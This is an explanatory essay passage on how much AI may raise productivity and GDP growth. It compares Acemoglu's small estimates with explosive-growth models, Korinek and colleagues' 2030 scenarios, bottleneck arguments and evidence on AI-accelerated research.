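Frey thinks one of those steps, checking, will hold AI back for longer than anything held back the personal computer. Nobody has to redo a spreadsheet's arithmetic, but AI can make plausible mistakes, and finding them takes the same expertise that AI was supposed to replace. In April 2026 the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell had to answer for invented citations that opposing lawyers had found in a court filing. Frey calls the time spent on such checks a "verification tax" and subtracts it from the time AI saves.

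Frey's best evidence is a randomised trial in which experienced programmers, working on their own projects, took about 19% longer when they could use AI. But that trial used tools from early 2025, and agents have improved a great deal since. Frey also accepts that AI speeds up work whose results are easy to check, citing the customer-service experiment. The tax probably varies widely between tasks.

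Acemoglu called AI's progress "spell-binding" in April, Hemmadi reports, but he still doubts that firms can put it to much use soon. In a May interview, MIT's *Three things in AI to watch, according to a Nobel-winning economist* (2026), he discussed agents and the shortage of useful applications. Many jobs involve a range of tasks, and he thinks agents still struggle to move between them as a person does. He has also called selling agents as replacements for people "a losing proposition", as quoted by MIT, and wants companies to design them to make people more capable.

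The point about jobs is now somewhat weaker, because AI agents are completing more of the whole freelance projects on the Remote Labor Index. His point about applications has held up better, since the smaller firms that most need ready-made products still use AI the least.

### Data centres and GDP

AI is also already affecting GDP through the money companies spend on it. GDP includes investment in the year it takes place, whether or not it ever pays off. Suppose a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, $6 billion of it on imported servers and $4 billion on American builders, engineers and software. Investment rises by $10 billion, but statisticians subtract the imports, so GDP rises by $4 billion.

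Productivity need not rise. If the builders and engineers who produced that $4 billion of output produce as much per hour as they would have on an office block, output per hour does not change. Once the data centre is running, the extra capital can raise labour productivity, but it does not by itself raise TFP.

Soto and colleagues estimate that investment in software, data centres, power facilities and computer equipment contributed meaningfully to US growth from the start of 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, though in some quarters imports offset much of that contribution. A strong GDP figure in those months is therefore weak evidence that AI was making anyone more productive.

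### How large an effect would be visible

The official statistics could not show an effect as small as the 0.06 points a year that Acemoglu estimates. In 2025 quarterly productivity growth ranged from −0.9% to 5.2% at an annual rate. In November the Bureau of Labor Statistics revised its figure for the second quarter of 2026 from 1.4% to 2.1%, a change more than eleven times as large as Acemoglu's yearly effect.

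Averaging over many years removes some of the noise, but slowly. Suppose that annual growth typically strays one point from its average for reasons unrelated to AI, that each year is independent of the last, and that we know what the average would have been without AI. By the usual statistical standard of two standard errors, the time needed to detect an effect is then

years needed ≈ (2 × 1 ÷ effect in points)²

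Acemoglu's effect of 0.064 points a year would take nearly a thousand years to detect. Adding the investment he expects to follow brings his estimate of AI's effect on GDP growth to at most 0.16 points a year, which would still take more than 150 years to detect. Goldman's estimate of 1.5 points would take about two years. In practice each would take longer, because nobody knows what growth would have been without AI.

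AI is probably not yet raising annual productivity growth by the 1.5 percentage points that Goldman estimated. Productivity grew by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026, so if AI had contributed that much, everything else would have contributed only 0.6 points, less than half the average growth rate of 2007–19.

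## Models in which AI makes growth transformative or explosive

Slow productivity growth today does not rule out very fast growth later. In some economists' models, AI eventually makes the economy grow by 20% or 30% a year. According to the Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth*, Tom Davidson calls growth explosive when it reaches about 30% a year, as do Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu. At that rate, the world economy would double every two to three years.

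AI could make growth transformative or explosive through two mechanisms. If machines replace workers, a shortage of people no longer limits output, because companies can build more machines. And if AI does research, a larger economy can pay for more research, which makes the economy larger still. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones analysed both mechanisms in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019). Davidson (2021) and Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) explain how these mechanisms could make growth explosive.

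### Machines that replace workers

A bakery with ten bakers gains a lot from a second oven and almost nothing from a twentieth, because nobody is free to use it. If machines could also do the bakers' work, the owner could buy ovens and bakers together, and each dollar invested would add as much output as the one before. The economy would then grow as fast as its stock of machines:

growth rate = saving rate × output per unit of capital − depreciation

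Suppose people save and invest 25% of output, and 5% of capital wears out each year. If a dollar of capital yields a third of a dollar of output a year, the economy grows by 25% × ⅓ − 5%, or 3.3%. If it yields a dollar, growth is 20%. For growth to reach 30%, each dollar of capital would have to yield $1.40 of output a year.

So replacing every worker is not enough for fast growth; the machines also have to be cheap for what they produce. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, by Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026), puts US capital at 3.5 times annual output. At that ratio, the formula gives growth of about 2%, roughly what the US has now. An AI system that does a $100,000 job on $50,000 of hardware would speed up growth far more than one that needs $500,000 of hardware.

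Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh (2024) modelled the move to full automation. They ranked tasks by complexity and assumed that AI can do more complex tasks as computing power grows. If the complexity of human work has a limit, AI eventually does all of it. In their baseline scenario for artificial general intelligence, growth reaches about 18% a year and wages fall by about 85%.

Acemoglu's own task model would allow something similar. If machines were productive enough, output would become infinite, and he excludes that case by assumption. This is reasonable in a ten-year forecast, but it means we can't use his model to judge whether explosive growth is possible.

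### Machines that do research

Economists often describe research with an idea production function:

growth rate of ideas = c × R^λ ÷ A^β

A is the stock of ideas, R is the amount of research and c is a constant. λ is 1 if doubling research doubles the flow of discoveries, and lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find as the stock grows.

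Suppose a 1% rise in A raises output by η%, and research always gets the same share of output. Research then rises by η% too, and the growth rate of ideas changes by about λη − β per cent. Growth keeps accelerating if λη is greater than β.

By this test, automating research alone probably would not make growth explode. Korinek and colleagues set λ at 1 and take a β of 3.1 from a study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, with ideas measured by TFP and research by the number of researchers. In a textbook economy, η is 1 ÷ (1 − capital's share of income), once investment has caught up. Capital's share is about 40% today, which makes η 1.7. Capital's share would have to reach about 68% for η to pass 3.1. So even if AI did all research, growth would jump and then slow again unless machines also did much of the economy's other work. This calculation assumes that an AI researcher always costs the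 same amount of output. If AI researchers keep getting cheaper, acceleration is easier to reach.

### Bottlenecks

Both mechanisms are weaker if people still have to do some of the tasks. Suppose half of an economy's work is paperwork and half is hands-on work such as building and nursing, and AI makes the paperwork free. The result depends on how easily one kind of work can stand in for the other, which economists measure by the elasticity of substitution. At an elasticity of 0.5, a 10% fall in the relative price of paperwork makes people use only about 5% more of it relative to hands-on work. Output is then

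output = 2 ÷ (1/paperwork + 1/hands-on work)

Both kinds of work start at 1, so output is 1. With unlimited paperwork, output is twice the amount of hands-on work. If the clerks don't move into other work, hands-on work stays at 1 and output only doubles. If they all become builders and nurses as good as the existing ones, hands-on work doubles and output quadruples. After that, output stops growing until hands-on work improves.

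A quadrupling is still enormous, and its effect on annual growth depends on how long it takes. Growth would average about 15% a year if it took ten years and about 3.5% if it took forty.

Hulten's theorem is unreliable for changes this large. Acemoglu enters AI's gain as a percentage saving in cost, which can't exceed 100%. If paperwork became free, his formula would give a gain of 50%, when output should quadruple. Korinek and colleagues enter the gain in logarithms of productivity, and their simplified formula can overstate large gains from automation, even though it leaves out reinvestment and faster research. If paperwork became ten times as productive, the formula would put output at 3.2 times its old level, while the correct figure is 2.3. The formula keeps paperwork's share of spending fixed, but people spend a smaller share of their income on paperwork as it gets cheaper, so further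 improvements matter less. For numbers as small as Acemoglu's, the error hardly matters.

Aghion, Jones and Jones showed that bottlenecks can keep growth steady even when machines do nearly everything, and can prevent an explosion when AI automates research. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, tried to measure how strongly these bottlenecks hold growth back. They estimate that without any automation after 1950, US private businesses would have had essentially no TFP growth through 2023. In their simulation, machines gradually take over the production of both goods and ideas. Growth speeds up for at least 75 years, but output is only 4% higher in 2040 than it would be without the acceleration, and 19% higher in 2060.

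They also ran a version in which machines eventually do everything and income becomes infinite, and another in which people always keep a few tasks. The two paths look very similar for the first 75 years. An economist could therefore believe that AI will one day make growth explosive and still expect it to add little to growth by 2040.

Jones and Tonetti call their numbers very preliminary. They used ChatGPT to estimate how many tasks each industry had automated, and they consider this the weakest part of the work. They based the simulation on past automation, so its projections will be too slow if AI spreads through the economy much faster than earlier machines did. The essay *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* suggests adding to their model "digital workers" that companies could multiply by investing in AI. These workers would ease the shortage of labour if they could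 do the tasks that are holding output back.

The research group Epoch AI gets much faster growth from its model *GATE* (2025), which links investment in computing power and better algorithms to automation and output. According to Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux*, growth in GATE may exceed 20% a year when AI has automated only 30% of tasks, and reaches 30% when it has automated about 50% to 70%. Bottlenecks matter less in GATE because automation happens quickly, so a large one-off gain arrives within a few years.

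### Three scenarios for 2030

In a September 2026 paper for the Anthropic Institute, Korinek and colleagues calculated what AI would do to the US economy by the start of 2030 under three sets of assumptions. They did not say how likely each set is.

| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that AI can affect | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| How often people use AI for those tasks | 20% | 40% | 60% |
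| Share of all work done with AI | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| Productivity gain where AI is used | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks per task automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| TFP, compared with no AI | +0.7% | +3.1% | +13.4% |
| GDP, compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth in the year to 2030 | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |

Without AI, GDP would grow by 2% a year. The modest scenario's TFP gain is almost the same as Acemoglu's 0.66%, but it comes sooner. The MIT Stone Center converts the three scenarios' TFP gains to 0.12, 0.51 and 2.10 percentage points a year. Even the substantial scenario's 0.51 is below Aghion and Bunel's 0.68.

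Most of the difference between the scenarios comes from how fast AI spreads. Korinek, who leads Anthropic's research on the economics of transformative AI, told Michigan Public that AI has no economic impact if nobody uses it (*A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact the U.S. economy*, 2026). Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and people used it for about 10% of that work, so AI had a part in 1.4% of all work. That share would have to nearly triple in three and a half years for the modest scenario and grow about twentyfold for the extreme one.

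In the extreme scenario, GDP rises by much more than TFP because companies invest heavily, leaving the capital stock 56% larger than it would be without AI. The GDP gain is 32%, but it would be 21% if the supply of capital were much less flexible and 43% if capital were unlimited at an unchanged return.

The 15.4% growth rate also applies to a period when AI is spreading very fast. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI affects only cognitive jobs, such as management, sales and office work, which employ 62% of workers, and they leave out advances in robotics. Once AI had taken over most of this work, growth from this source would have to slow.

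Faster research adds almost nothing to these results. Even in the extreme scenario, the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger in 2030 than it would be without AI. Korinek and colleagues assume that research gets a fixed share of GDP, so it expands only as much as the economy does. They also don't let new ideas improve AI itself, and they call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound. Yet Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* describes the extreme scenario as "likely driven by recursively self-improving AI systems", or AI that helps build better AI. The calculation includes any such self-improvement only in its assumptions about what AI can do by 2030, so the paper can't show how much AI research speeds up growth.

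### Why Moll and Imas expect 4 to 5 percent

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said that AI could push growth to something like 10% to 15% a year. Moll and Imas (2026), in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?*, consider that extremely unlikely within 10 to 15 years, although they think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way. They show that even an undergraduate growth model can produce explosive growth, but they regard 4% to 5% as a much more reasonable baseline. They stress that this baseline is very uncertain and not a forecast.

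They suggest first asking how much richer people will be in 15 years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that doubles in that time grows by 4.7% a year. One that grows by 16.6% a year is ten times as large after 15 years and a hundred times as large after 30.

In their view, double-digit growth requires five things to be true at once:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
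- People keep spending heavily on the things it automates.
- Somebody buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyberattacks don't destroy much of the gain.
- AI automates research and development, and technology improves explosively.

The condition about spending is the bottleneck problem applied to what consumers buy. If people spend their higher incomes on live music, personal care or houses in popular places, cheaper software does little for total growth. Scarce physical resources could also limit growth. The historian Ian Morris, quoted by the Foundation for American Innovation, points out that even ordinary growth would make the world economy about 30 times larger in a century, and that today's kinds of resources could not support an economy that size.

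Demand could also fall if AI takes away the wages people spend. *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?* discusses the writer Martin Ford's argument that a mass-market economy must decline once most people lose their jobs, because workers are also the customers. This limit is less physical than a shortage of land or nurses, since governments could give people money to spend and central banks could cut interest rates, though both would have to act quickly.

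Moll and Imas's condition about research seems too strict. With cheap enough machines, reinvestment alone can produce 20% growth, and Korinek and colleagues reach 15.4% with almost no contribution from faster research across the economy. Moll and Imas have a stronger case if the rapid AI progress in Korinek and colleagues' scenario itself depends on AI doing the research.

They have also bet that US real GDP per person will grow by less than 15% in every year through 2033. They would narrowly lose in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario. The bet only loosely tests their view that double-digit growth is extremely unlikely, because they would still win if growth reached 12%.

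### Whether AI is speeding up research

In 2024 Acemoglu left science out of his estimate because he thought large advances were unlikely within ten years. But in an article for Fortune (2024), he accepted that AI could "revolutionize the process of science" and lead to new materials and products. MIT Sloan quotes him as writing that his estimates would change considerably only if AI affected more tasks or got better at making discoveries.

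Tyler Cowen objected at the time that Acemoglu was "the prisoner of his own assumptions". If large gains from science came in years 10 to 15, Cowen argued, the paper would be misleading even if its ten-year figure were right. That is a fair criticism of anyone who uses 0.66% to describe AI's long-run effect, but the figure could still be right for 2034.

AI has made major advances in mathematics much sooner than Acemoglu expected. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude, guided by the mathematician Levent Alpöge, proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers, as Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. Moll and Imas had already pointed to OpenAI's solution of the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, as a sign of exploding capabilities. An estimate of AI's effect on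 growth can no longer plausibly leave out science on the ground that AI can't make major discoveries within ten years.

The evidence on whether AI is speeding up AI research is mixed. OpenAI reported in *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) that in October its agents completed, unaided, an estimated 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Success ranged from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that serves models. Google DeepMind reported in October that its AI progress had not sped up significantly, although AI wrote most of its production code, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. A month later Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior leader at the lab, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains, The News International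 reported.

OpenAI's 46% doesn't mean that research goes 46% faster. If tasks of this length take up a third of researchers' time and agents finish 46% of them, that frees about 15% of researchers' time. They could then do 18% more research, unless longer projects, decisions about what to try or the wait for computing power hold them up.

A discovery has to go through several more steps before it raises measured TFP. A proof that anyone can read for free adds nothing to GDP until someone uses it to make something better or cheaper. A new material has to work outside the computer, and then a company has to build a factory and find buyers. If a drug takes two years of desk work and eight years of laboratory work and clinical trials, it would still take eight years even if AI cut the desk work to nothing. Mathematics has moved so fast partly because a computer can check a proof without laboratory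 work or trials. Official statistics may also understate the benefit when a product improves more than its price shows.

Still, faster research could easily outweigh the savings Acemoglu counts. Suppose TFP would grow by 1% a year without AI, and AI doubles effective research in every field from now on. With Korinek and colleagues' values for the idea production function, TFP growth doubles to 2% at first, then slows as ideas get harder to find. After ten years, TFP is about 8% higher than it would have been without AI, twelve times Acemoglu's total. If discoveries take five years to reach production, the gain in that decade is about 4%. If, with the same delay, AI doubles research only in fields that produce a tenth of TFP growth, the gain is about 0.4%, less than Acemoglu expects from cheaper tasks alone.
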